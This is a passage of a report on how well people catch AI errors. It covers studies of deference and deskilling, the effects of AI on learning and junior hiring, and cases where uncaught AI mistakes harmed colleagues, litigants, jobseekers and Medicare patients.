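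Feedback doesn't always work either. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, in The Parliament Magazine, reports an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how it worked. The article also gives examples of successful oversight, including British child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's wrong advice. It concludes that the law should require tests of whether human oversight works in each case.

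Another way to help checkers is to have them form their own view before they see the AI's. Xu and colleagues randomly varied the order and found that people tended to defer more when they saw the AI's suggestion first. Among doctors who saw a language model's explanation, the share who were right only when the AI was right was 19 percentage points higher when the suggestion came first. But the researchers divided the 153 doctors among eight versions of the experiment, so the difference is only three or four people. The order made no clear difference to the final accuracy of either the doctors or the untrained participants.

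Evidence from screening is more encouraging. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. Mammograms with a high enough AI risk score went to a group discussion, even when neither radiologist had found anything suspicious. This worked better than the usual reading by two radiologists. The AI could flag cancers that the radiologists had missed, but couldn't influence their first judgement.

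A radiologist can judge an image before opening the AI's result without losing much time, but an analyst who wrote a whole report before reading the AI's version would save no time by using AI. It would be quicker for the analyst to write down rough guesses for the two or three most important figures before opening the draft. The analyst would then notice if the AI's sales figure was ten times too high, but probably not if it was 5% too high.

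### Whether the heaviest users of AI can check it

Many of the occupations that use AI most employ people with a lot of expertise, which should help them notice its errors. But these occupations differ in how soon workers learn about a mistake and how easily they can look for one. Nobody has measured detection rates by occupation, so the last two columns of this table are inferences from the experiments and from what the work involves.

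| Occupation | Use AI at work | What makes errors easier to catch | What makes them harder to catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public relations specialists | 80.4% | They know their client and can look up names and dates | Fluent text can hide a false claim |
| Chief executives | 79.7% | They know the business well | They ask about many fields, and staff may hesitate to correct them |
| Personal financial advisors | 79.7% | They can compare figures with a client's records | Bad advice may take years to show |
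| Software developers | 78.8% | Tests reveal some faults within minutes | Other faults pass the tests, and reviewers have more code to read |

Software developers are probably in the best position to catch errors, because a program that crashes gives them the kind of immediate feedback that helped in Shaw and Nave's experiment. They have this advantage only for faults their tests can find.

People's professional expertise also helps only when they use AI for work they know, and OpenAI's data suggest that they often use it for other work. A financial advisor who asks AI to compare two pension products is more like the doctors in these studies. The same advisor asking it to explain a clause in a client's divorce settlement is closer to the untrained people looking at moles, and a well-written explanation could easily mislead them.

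Having someone else check the output helps if that person knows the subject and has time to apply that knowledge. A senior lawyer could probably correct the advisor's reading of the divorce settlement. Lower-paid data workers often lack both the knowledge and the time. But they didn't ask for the answers they judge, so they may feel less attached to them than a user who has already started writing the rest of the report.

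People who receive AI output in occupations that use AI little may still be good at catching certain errors. A licensed practical nurse might question a dose, and a medical secretary might notice from the calendar that an AI-written letter gives the wrong appointment date. But both need permission to question a document that appears to come from a doctor.

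## Whether checkers keep their skill and new ones are trained

A nurse can question a dose because she has handled thousands of doses herself. If AI takes over most of a job, the people who check its work may lack that experience. Today's checkers may get worse at tasks they no longer do, and beginners may never learn them. The lack of newly trained checkers might not become obvious for ten years.

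### Polish doctors before and after AI

The most direct evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. The centres switched the AI on or off according to the date, so the same doctors kept doing many examinations without it.

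The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. Before, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of those 648 patients, 39 more than they did.

These 19 doctors were veterans. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had nearly 28 years of experience on average.

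The rate fell by about 21% of its original value. If the error detection rate of the staff in the first section's department fell by the same proportion, from 70% to 55%, they would miss 33 of the 50 wrong outputs instead of 29. Looking for growths is different from reading reports, so this only gives a sense of scale.

### Other explanations for the drop

The study had no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI, so something else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. The share of patients with a detected adenoma also depends on how many patients have one.

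The mix of patients changed after Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. The later patients were slightly younger and included more men. Budzyń and colleagues still found a clear drop after adjusting for age group and sex, but they couldn't adjust for unrecorded differences. For more than a third of the patients, they didn't know the reason for the examination, and they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

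Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, similarly cautioned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that factors other than AI might have influenced the findings.

The examinations with AI are another reason for doubt. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% they had found without it in the earlier period, though this difference could be due to chance. If the doctors had only become worse at working alone, we would expect their rate with AI to be at least as high as the old rate. The lower rate suggests that the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or that the doctors were searching less carefully both with and without AI.

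The drop was also larger among the five women doctors, whose rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, than among the 14 men, whose rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. By a rough calculation, the women account for two-thirds of the 39 missing patients. People who have an unusually good few months tend to do less well in the next few, with or without AI, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain the large falls at the centres that started with the highest rates.

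The doctors found as many advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, per examination as before. This is reassuring, but advanced adenomas are rare, so the margin of error is wide enough to include a fall of almost half.

Even if AI caused the drop, lack of practice is an unlikely reason. The doctors still did 47% of their examinations without AI, and three months is short compared with 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors came to rely on the software and were less motivated and focused without it. A lapse of attention might disappear much faster than a loss of skill.

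### Later studies found no lasting loss

A Norwegian trial tested how doctors perform after AI is taken away. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across (a polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma).

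| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with more than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. After the AI was removed, their detection rate was about the same as at the start, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' rate barely changed at any stage.

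Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Yuichi Mori, a gastroenterologist, worked on both studies, so they do not come from rival groups.

The Norwegian result is only limited evidence that doctors keep their skill when they use AI. The AI made no clear difference to the experienced doctors' performance while they had it, so they may have largely ignored it, in which case it was unlikely to erode their skill. The margin of error for this group also allows for a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one. For the less experienced doctors, about a year and a half passed between the first and final phases, and improvement from ordinary practice in that time could have hidden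 a loss of skill.

A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found that doctors' unaided detection held up after AI arrived. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas seemed to improve faster. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this a reassuring signal. Pedersen and colleagues point out that it is hard to separate the effect of AI from normal learning over three years. In the wider research on medical AI that Sánchez reviewed, only the Polish study gave direct evidence on whether doctors lose skill.

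In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration advised airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions allowed, because constant use of automated systems could weaken their ability to recover a plane that gets into trouble. A consulting firm could similarly have each analyst write an occasional report without AI. The Polish centres in effect did something similar by turning the software off on some days. If AI did cause the drop there, regular unaided work was not enough to prevent it.

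### Programmers who learn with AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people who don't yet have a skill acquire it when AI helps with the work. They did the research at Anthropic, which has little commercial interest in finding that AI tools harm learning.

The experiment involved 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half of them, chosen at random, had access to an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on debugging, reading code and understanding the main concepts, which are the skills a person needs to check AI-written code.

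The AI group scored an average of 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, which is about 15% of the available points, though the paper reports the difference as 17%. The gap was widest on the debugging questions. The AI group was not significantly faster either, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

Participants without AI probably learned more because they ran into more errors and had to work out the causes themselves. The median was three errors each, compared with one in the AI group. Some of these errors appear only when a programmer has misunderstood how Trio works, so programmers who fix them learn what the quiz tested.

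More than half of the participants had been programming for at least seven years, and the AI group scored lower at every level of experience. A senior developer can be a beginner again when their company adopts a new tool, and may then have to review AI-written code that uses it.

### Ways of using AI that preserved learning

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the participants' screens and sorted 24 members of the AI group by how they used the assistant.

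| What the person did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with a few questions, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
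| Had AI repeatedly find or fix their errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

People in both the best and fourth-best rows started with AI-written code, but the two in the best row then spent a few more minutes asking how it worked. Retyping the AI's code by hand took longer than pasting it and didn't lead to better scores, so an employer would gain nothing by banning copy and paste.

The groups are very small, and people chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked about concepts may already have been better or more curious programmers. The experiment shows that giving people AI lowered their scores on average, but not that a low scorer would have done well by asking different questions.

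The participants also had little reason to learn. They received a flat $150 and instructions to finish as fast as possible, and they took the quiz straight afterwards. An employee who expects to use Trio for years might take more care. But Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than their chat assistant did, because using an agent takes even less thought.

Their early test runs show how hard it can be to make people practise without AI. In the first, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without it used it anyway. After the researchers gave a stricter warning, about 25% still did. The participants were paid online volunteers, but a manager who tells trainees to write their first reports without AI could have the same trouble.

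### Tutors that give hints instead of answers

For *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues ran a trial of two AI tutors in Turkish secondary schools. Some pupils practised maths with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version that gave hints prepared with teachers and withheld the answers, and some without AI. Pupils with either tutor did much better in practice than those without. In a later exam without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17% worse than those who had practised without AI, while those who had used the hints-only version did about as well as the group without AI.

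The researchers assigned the tutors, so the pupils' own choices can't explain the difference. The study also shows why employers may miss the problem. Anyone who saw only the practice work would have thought the pupils with the ordinary chatbot were learning more than those without AI.

In Turkey, the hints-only tutor avoided harm but did not raise exam results. A well-designed tutor may do better. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial with 165 British secondary school students. Supervised help from LearnLM, a model adapted for teaching, was at least as effective as help from a human tutor.

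Even an ordinary chatbot can help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay, with or without AI, then took a test without it. Students who had used AI scored higher, and part of the gain remained a week later. The gain lasted for those who used AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them.

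This seems to contradict Shen and Tamkin, who found a loss on average. The results may differ because the AI replaced different work. The students with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and looking for information, which helps on a test of knowledge. The programmers with AI skipped debugging, which was much of what they needed to learn. A trainee auditor might therefore learn accounting rules faster with a chatbot, but still need to reconcile some accounts by hand to learn how they go wrong.

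### Fewer young workers in exposed occupations

Good training helps only people who have a job where they can use it. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from ADP, which runs payroll for many American employers. The records cover the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month.

The economists rank occupations by exposure score and compare the most exposed two-fifths with the rest. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. Their employment in the more exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier, the shortfall was 15%. Older workers show no comparable gap.

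Employment of young people fell mostly because employers hired fewer of them, not because they dismissed those they had. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people tend to have Claude do a whole task instead of working on it with them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can replace knowledge people learn from textbooks more easily than knowledge they gain on the job. If so, employers still want experienced people but are cutting the jobs in which people get that experience.

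The economists describe these as early signs, not proof that AI is the cause, and their own checks give several reasons for caution:

- **Education:** Exposed occupations employ more graduates. In a comparison of the most and least exposed fifths, the gap for young workers is 18 percentage points, but it shrinks to nine after an adjustment for the share of graduates in each occupation.
- **The pandemic:** Exposed occupations grew unusually fast in 2020 and then lost ground. They were back to roughly their earlier position by late 2022, so a return to normal doesn't explain the later decline.
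- **Other data:** From 2022 to 2024, the gap was 13 points in the payroll data but only two in a large government survey, small enough to be due to chance. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, where both show more than 20 points.

That last result matters most here, because these industries employ many of the people who might later check AI-written reports, contracts and code.

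In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger use résumés and job postings to compare firms that adopt generative AI with firms that don't. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, this study also finds that fewer people are entering junior roles.

### Why another study finds no effect

Hartley and colleagues compare occupations before and after ChatGPT's release and find no statistically significant effect of AI on job postings or layoffs. For every ten percentage points of extra predicted AI use, job postings fell by 2.7% relative to other occupations, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 8% to a small rise. The monthly risk of going from a job into unemployment rose by 0.14 percentage points, from a base of about 1.1%, and this rise could also be due to chance.

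These results can be true at the same time as a fall in junior hiring, because the studies measure different things.

| Study | What it compares | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Employment by age and occupation in the same firms | A decline limited to young workers | Young people finding jobs at firms outside the data |
| Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger | Firms that adopt AI and firms that don't | A change in junior hiring when a firm adopts AI | Whether the firm would have hired fewer juniors anyway |
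| Hartley and colleagues | Postings and layoffs across whole occupations | A broad collapse in hiring, or mass layoffs | A decline limited to beginners |

If a fifth of an occupation's postings are for beginners, and these fall by 19% while the others stay the same, total postings fall by only 3.8%. Hartley and colleagues' method could easily miss a drop that small. Their postings data also end in February 2025, before the gap in the payroll data reached its current size. Their result on layoffs agrees with the payroll study, which also finds that dismissals don't explain the gap.

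Hartley and colleagues do find a significant fall in postings when they use a different exposure score, from Anthropic, with 11% fewer postings for every ten points of extra predicted use. They give this result little weight because the score is based largely on how people actually use AI, and firms that are already cutting costs may be the keenest to use AI.

There is good evidence against mass layoffs up to late 2025, and reasonable but disputed evidence that employers are hiring fewer beginners for exposed work. The second finding matters more for the supply of checkers, which depends on

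new checkers = beginners hired × share who stay × share who learn to check well

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a profession hires 1,000 beginners a year, half of them stay for ten years, and 80% of those who stay learn to check well. Each year's intake then produces 400 good checkers. If hiring falls by a fifth and only 60% of those who stay learn to check well, the number falls to 240. These two fairly modest declines together reduce the supply of good checkers by 40%, and employers would not notice for a decade. Firms with fewer juniors could train each of them better, if senior staff who are already busy reviewing AI output had the time.

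### Whether delegation has to erode skill

People can delegate work to AI and keep learning. In Anthropic's June 2026 survey of Claude users, those who delegated more reported learning as much as other users did. Someone who has AI format a spreadsheet, for example, may use the saved time to work out what the figures mean.

However, the survey asked people to judge their own learning. Such judgements can be accurate. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the programmers without AI said they had learned more, and they scored higher on the quiz. Several in the AI group admitted that they had been lazy or still had gaps in their understanding. But they were judging a task they had just finished, while a worker who has delegated for a year may have no recent unaided work to compare with. Access to a chatbot can also raise people's confidence, as it did in Shaw and Nave's puzzles.

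The survey also compared Claude users only with one another, so all of them could be learning less than they would without AI. People who delegate may also be learning different skills. A developer who hands most of the coding to an agent could learn a lot about giving instructions and splitting up projects while slowly forgetting how to trace a fault.

Some of that forgetting would be harmless. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz because anyone can look up the exact form of a command. A checker who forgets the exact form can still recognise a bad design. Employers therefore need to preserve only the manual skills that help people notice and understand errors.

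### Where uneven adoption puts the risk

Nobody has tracked checking skill by occupation over time, so the rest of this section is inference from the adoption figures and the experiments.

Workers in the occupations that use AI most are likely to lose practice first. Software developers are the clearest case because they are among the workers most likely to use AI, and employment of young developers has fallen. Experts could therefore write less code, while there are fewer beginners and they learn less from writing it. But developers get quick feedback on many of AI's mistakes, which should teach them where to look for errors.

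The risk is probably smaller where people use AI for only part of their work, as most still do. A public relations specialist who gets a first draft from a chatbot but checks the facts and rewrites the opening still practises much of the job. Colleagues who don't use AI also stay skilled at doing the work without it. Even some developers don't use it, and a team could ask them to review code or teach juniors.

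Most customer service representatives don't use AI themselves, but chatbots can still deprive new staff of practice. They used to learn the products by answering easy questions, which a chatbot can now handle. Newcomers may instead start with harder cases, such as an angry customer whose refund has already gone wrong twice, and have to judge whether the chatbot gave bad advice without ever having handled an ordinary refund.

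Workers in occupations that make little use of AI will probably keep their manual skills longest. A licensed practical nurse should remain good at spotting a strange dose, but she gets little experience of AI's typical mistakes. If an AI-written care plan lists an allergy that the patient doesn't have, she may assume that a colleague recorded it, because people don't usually invent allergies.

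## Who bears the errors that nobody catches

If the nurse believes the false allergy is real, the patient may not get the best antibiotic for an infection. Neither of them used AI, but both depended on its output. A programmer, by contrast, might ask AI a hundred questions a day, throw away the bad answers and lose only a little time.

People can depend on AI without using it. When a user misses an error, a colleague may waste an afternoon on it, or a customer or member of the public may lose money or a court case. The person who signed the work may also face consequences.

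### Colleagues who receive bad AI work

In September 2025, the coaching company BetterUp and the Stanford Social Media Lab surveyed full-time American desk workers about "workslop", their word for AI-made work that looks finished but is unhelpful or wrong. According to BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI “workslop”*, 40% believed they had received some in the past month. More than half (53%) admitted that some of the work they send may be workslop. Fortune (2025) gives the sample size as 1,150, while BetterUp gives both 1,150 and 1,004.

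Recipients said they spent an average of 1 hour and 51 minutes dealing with each instance, about 20 minutes more than the sender would have needed to do the work without AI. BetterUp values the lost time at $186 a month for each affected employee. If 40% of employees at a 10,000-person company were affected every month, the loss would be about $9 million a year (10,000 × 0.4 × $186 × 12).

These figures depend on recipients guessing that AI was involved, so they could include a muddled memo that a colleague wrote unaided. They also leave out errors that recipients didn't notice. BetterUp recommends its own coaching platform as a remedy, so it benefits if the problem looks expensive.

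Managers were more likely than individual contributors to have received workslop (54% against 38.5%). BetterUp reports that 40% of it went between peers, 19% went up to managers and 16% went down from leaders to their teams. Fortune gives slightly different numbers and describes the upward and downward figures as shares of respondents. If that is right, the workslop sent up falls on a smaller group than the workslop sent down, because almost everyone has a boss but only some people have direct reports.

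Within offices, better-paid people seem to receive bad AI work somewhat more often, but they can send it back. A junior employee who gets a confusing AI-written brief from the boss may have to guess what it means.

### Invented citations in court

Courts keep the best public record of AI errors that got past the user, because the other side in a lawsuit has a strong reason to check the citations and the judge often writes down what happened. *AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin) collects decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually references to cases that don't exist. Charlotin had identified 2,334 of these decisions worldwide by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

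Vaquill, which sells legal data, analysed the database in October 2026 and found that people without a lawyer accounted for most of the American cases. The database doesn't record the size of lawyers' firms, so Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, looked it up for 114 American cases decided by October 2025. Some cases involved several firms, so the firms in the table add up to more than 114.

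| Who filed the document | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **All US cases, October 2026** | **1,492** | |
| People representing themselves | 885 | 59% |
| Lawyers | 587 | 39% |
| Others, such as expert witnesses | About 20 | 1% |
| **Law firms and agencies in 114 lawyers' cases, to October 2025** | **129** | |
| Lawyers working alone | 65 | 50% |
| Firms with 2 to 25 lawyers | 51 | 40% |
| Firms with more than 25 lawyers | 11 | 9% |
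| Government | 2 | 2% |

People who use AI to represent themselves in court are the only ones who check its output, and they bear the loss if it is wrong. As Pfefferkorn points out, most Americans can't afford a lawyer, so many turn to a free chatbot. In one of the earliest cases in the database, from Maine in 2023, the court dismissed a self-represented plaintiff's complaint and ordered them to pay the other side's costs.

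But judges are often lenient. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) describes at least 13 New York cases in a year, six involving people without a lawyer, and reports that the state's judges weren't imposing large fines on non-lawyers. Nationwide, at least 24 people who represented themselves had paid or owed a financial penalty by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*. The largest penalty was more than $66,000 in legal fees. Charlotin told Bloomberg Government that invented citations are often only one reason for a penalty and many of these people bring abusive lawsuits.

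The other side's lawyers also have to spend time searching for cases that don't exist, and their client usually pays for that time unless the court orders a refund.

### Why the number of cases is not an error rate

It is tempting to conclude that small firms are more careless than large ones. But the number of cases depends on four things:

cases in the database = AI-assisted filings × share with invented material × share that someone notices × share that a court discusses and Charlotin finds

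Suppose that small firms file 18,000 AI-assisted documents and large firms file 2,000. In both groups, 1% of the documents contain an invented citation, and half of those end up in the database. Small firms would then account for 90 of the 100 cases, the same share that Pfefferkorn found, even though both groups are equally careful. These numbers are hypothetical, but she does describe the American legal profession as dominated by small and solo practices.

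We also don't know how many documents people write with AI when they represent themselves. Shah and Levy's *Pro Se Automation* uses records of about 4.6 million federal civil cases to examine whether AI has changed how often people go to court without a lawyer. Such filings have risen sharply since powerful chatbots appeared. But Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts cautions in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that the research doesn't prove AI caused the rise. More people have also fallen behind on their debts, which can bring them to court.

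Comparisons between countries have the same problem. Matthew Lee, a barrister who keeps a separate British list, had counted 100 suspected and confirmed cases by October 2026 (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee, 2026). The American total is about 15 times as high, but the United States has far more people and, according to Charlotin, its court records are easier to search.

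Even the trend in cases is uncertain. Robert reports that the number fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better AI models and tools. However, cases take time to reach the database. Its total grew by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, but only 117 cases are from the fourth quarter. At least 33 of the additions must be older cases, so the latest figures will probably rise. Better models may also make errors that are harder to notice, such as citing a real case for something the judge never said.

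Charlotin thinks the total is small, "all things considered", and it probably is compared with the number of documents people file in court. But he can count only the errors that somebody caught.

### A government that got some of its money back

The Australian department that paid Deloitte for the report with made-up references was in a much stronger position than most people who receive AI errors. Newspapers reported the errors on 22 August 2025, and by early October Deloitte had refunded A$97,587, or 22% of the roughly A$440,000 contract (Australian Greens, *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*, 2025). A department spokesperson confirmed the refund to CFO Dive.

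The government had other ways to put pressure on Deloitte. The Finance Department asked every federal agency that had hired the firm in the past year about the quality of its work. It also investigated whether Deloitte had broken the code of conduct for government suppliers, and officials said they might ask the firm for more money, according to *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025), from the Australian Financial Review.

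Even so, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which commissioned the report, didn't find the errors itself, and taxpayers still paid about A$342,000 for the report. Corrections continued after the refund. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) notes that the department replaced the first corrected version in February 2026.

Another Australian government, Western Australia's, had a similar dispute with Deloitte in October 2026, when it asked for a quick refund on an A$166,000 study of university mergers. Stanciuc (2026), in *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*, reports that the study contained AI-generated references to sources that don't exist. It also gave A$399 million as the total of two costs that add up to A$659 million. A Reddit post gave the first public warning about the references. Deloitte had disclosed that it used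 AI for research, summaries and proofreading, but nobody has shown that AI caused the wrong total.

### Jobseekers who lost their benefits

The system that Deloitte reviewed for the Australian department, the Targeted Compliance Framework, had itself harmed people who were much less able to challenge it. The software helps enforce the conditions for unemployment benefits, such as applying for jobs and attending interviews. AAP reports that it automatically cancelled the payments of 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024. A law passed in 2022 required a human decision-maker to consider each person's circumstances first.

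The software followed fixed rules; it wasn't generative AI and didn't invent anything. The case is still relevant because it shows what can happen when a computer's output takes effect without the human check the law requires, and the person affected has little money or influence.

The department had draft advice in March 2024 about the risk that it was breaking the law, but it didn't pause the payment cancellations until July, and dozens more followed even then. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, found that the department appeared to have passed the risk to jobseekers instead of bearing it itself (quoted in InnovationAus' *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations*). A media release for the Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* describes people who need these payments as economically vulnerable.

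The department got a refund within seven weeks of the first newspaper report about its consultant's errors. In 2026, it was still preparing to invite jobseekers to claim compensation, according to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework compensation process*. Some of them had lost their payments up to four years earlier.

The comparison is a little unfair, because settling one contract is much easier than finding hundreds of people and working out what each of them lost. The people affected can also claim for non-financial harm. But someone who relies on benefits to pay the rent can't easily wait while the government works this out.

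### Medicare patients and AI review

Since January 2026, patients in six US states who have traditional Medicare, the public insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over, have needed advance approval for more than a dozen procedures. Private companies decide on the requests, and the government invited them to use AI. *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026) describes a retired carpenter who had chosen traditional Medicare to avoid this kind of approval, then found that an AI company would screen his spinal injection.

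Hanson explains in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* that a clinician must review every denial in the programme. But the companies' pay depends on requests that don't lead to a paid claim, so a company can lose money when its clinician overrules a denial. It also loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal, but that doesn't help patients who never appeal.

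The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had to sue for records of how the programme was working. According to Terzo, the records show 5,944 denials and a wait of 83 days. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) also reports widespread delays and accounts of harm to patients. The foundation campaigns on these issues, but the government's letters show that within three months officials had challenged four of the six companies over problems such as backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials.

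We can't tell from the records how many of the 5,944 denials were wrong, or whether AI was responsible. Federal officials argue that advance approval reduces fraud and waste (Tahir, 2026, *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*), so some of the denials may have prevented unnecessary treatment.

Private Medicare plans overturned 95% of the denials of skilled nursing care that patients appealed, according to Rock Health's *Denied by design*, which summarises a government inspector's report. That doesn't mean 95% of all denials were wrong, because patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. ACSH's *The AIgorithm That Said No* makes the same point about a lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth. The widely quoted 90% error rate for the company's prediction tool covers only decisions that people appealed.

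A high success rate on appeal suggests that patients who don't appeal are losing out. Suppose 1,000 patients are wrongly denied, 10% of them appeal, and 95% of those win. Appeals correct 95 errors and leave 905. A patient recovering from a stroke may be too ill to appeal and have no relative who can do it for them.

### What happens to the people who sign

The person who signed the work may also be penalized for an error. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, one lawyer used ChatGPT for legal research, and a colleague signed and filed the brief without checking the cases it cited. At least six of them didn't exist. When the other side questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted more text from ChatGPT as proof instead of correcting the mistake. They explained that their firm's subscription to a legal database gave them limited access to federal cases. The judge fined both lawyers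 and their firm $5,000 jointly.

Most lawyers in the database got a milder penalty or none. Of the 587 American cases that involve lawyers, Vaquill counts 116 (20%) with a professional sanction and 158 (27%) with a financial penalty or an order to pay fees. The median amount was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000. *After the Hallucination* (Feldman, 2026) reviewed 100 recent cases and found that delay, concealment and blaming others often made the consequences worse.

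Some lawyers try to blame subordinates. Vaquill reports that a Colorado lawyer discovered invented citations before a hearing, didn't tell the judge and falsely blamed an intern. He was suspended for a year and a day but had to serve only 90 days.

Courts sometimes make the employer pay more than the individual. After a brief for the Chicago Housing Authority misrepresented the law 14 times, a judge ordered one lawyer to pay $10,000 and the law firm to pay $49,500, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes another case, in which a New York court examined the duties of the firm and its supervising lawyers as well as those of the brief's author, and decided that no disciplinary investigation was necessary.

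Clients can also suffer when a court punishes their lawyer. In 2026, a federal judge barred a California lawyer from representing his clients in an insurance dispute after he relied on fictitious cases in three filings (Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*). The clients then had to continue without him.

Lawyers who sign a document have the authority to check it and can refuse to file it, but they don't always have enough time to check it. Pfefferkorn, drawing on an article by the news site 404 Media, describes lawyers who struggle with heavy caseloads, illness and caring for relatives. Lawyers who work alone have no colleague to read a brief before they file it.

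Large firms have more support, but it doesn't always prevent errors. Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading New York firm, had an AI policy, two compulsory training courses and a written instruction to verify everything. One of its partners still had to apologise to a bankruptcy judge for invented citations, the newsletter *The Small Firm Brief* reports. Expensive software doesn't eliminate errors either. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 study in which specialist legal research tools gave false information 17% to 33% of the time, though newer versions may do better.

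The Deloitte partner responsible for the Australian report left the firm. The head of the department that commissioned it believed that Deloitte had also disciplined staff for failing to check AI output, but she didn't know how many. The partner presumably had the authority to delay the report, but we don't know the others' rank or how much time they had.

Deloitte gave two accounts of its checking. In a September 2025 letter, released as the Department of Finance's *FOI 25-26/084* (2025), the firm wrote that staff had used AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format citations. It said they had reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. Six weeks later, the chief executive admitted in her apology that the firm had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes" (Deloitte, 2025). Both accounts could be true if the reviewers looked at the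 text without opening the sources.

These cases only partly fit the idea of the moral crumple zone, because most of the people we know about had the power to stop the document. But courts mainly see the lawyer who signed, and there may be no public record if a firm dismisses a paralegal or junior analyst over the same mistake.

For most office workers, the most likely penalty is a worse reputation. In BetterUp's survey, about half of the people who received workslop thought less of the sender's ability and reliability, and 42% trusted the sender less. Nearly a third were less keen to work with the sender again.

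### Whether low-paid people bear more of the harm

Some of this evidence supports the claim that low-paid people and those who rarely use AI bear more of its failures. Jobseekers lost money they needed for basic expenses because of a system they didn't choose. Medicare patients can be denied treatment without ever using AI themselves, although many of them aren't poor. People who represent themselves account for most of the American court cases. Many probably can't afford a lawyer, but the database doesn't record their income. They do use AI, so their cases are relevant only to the claim about low-paid people.

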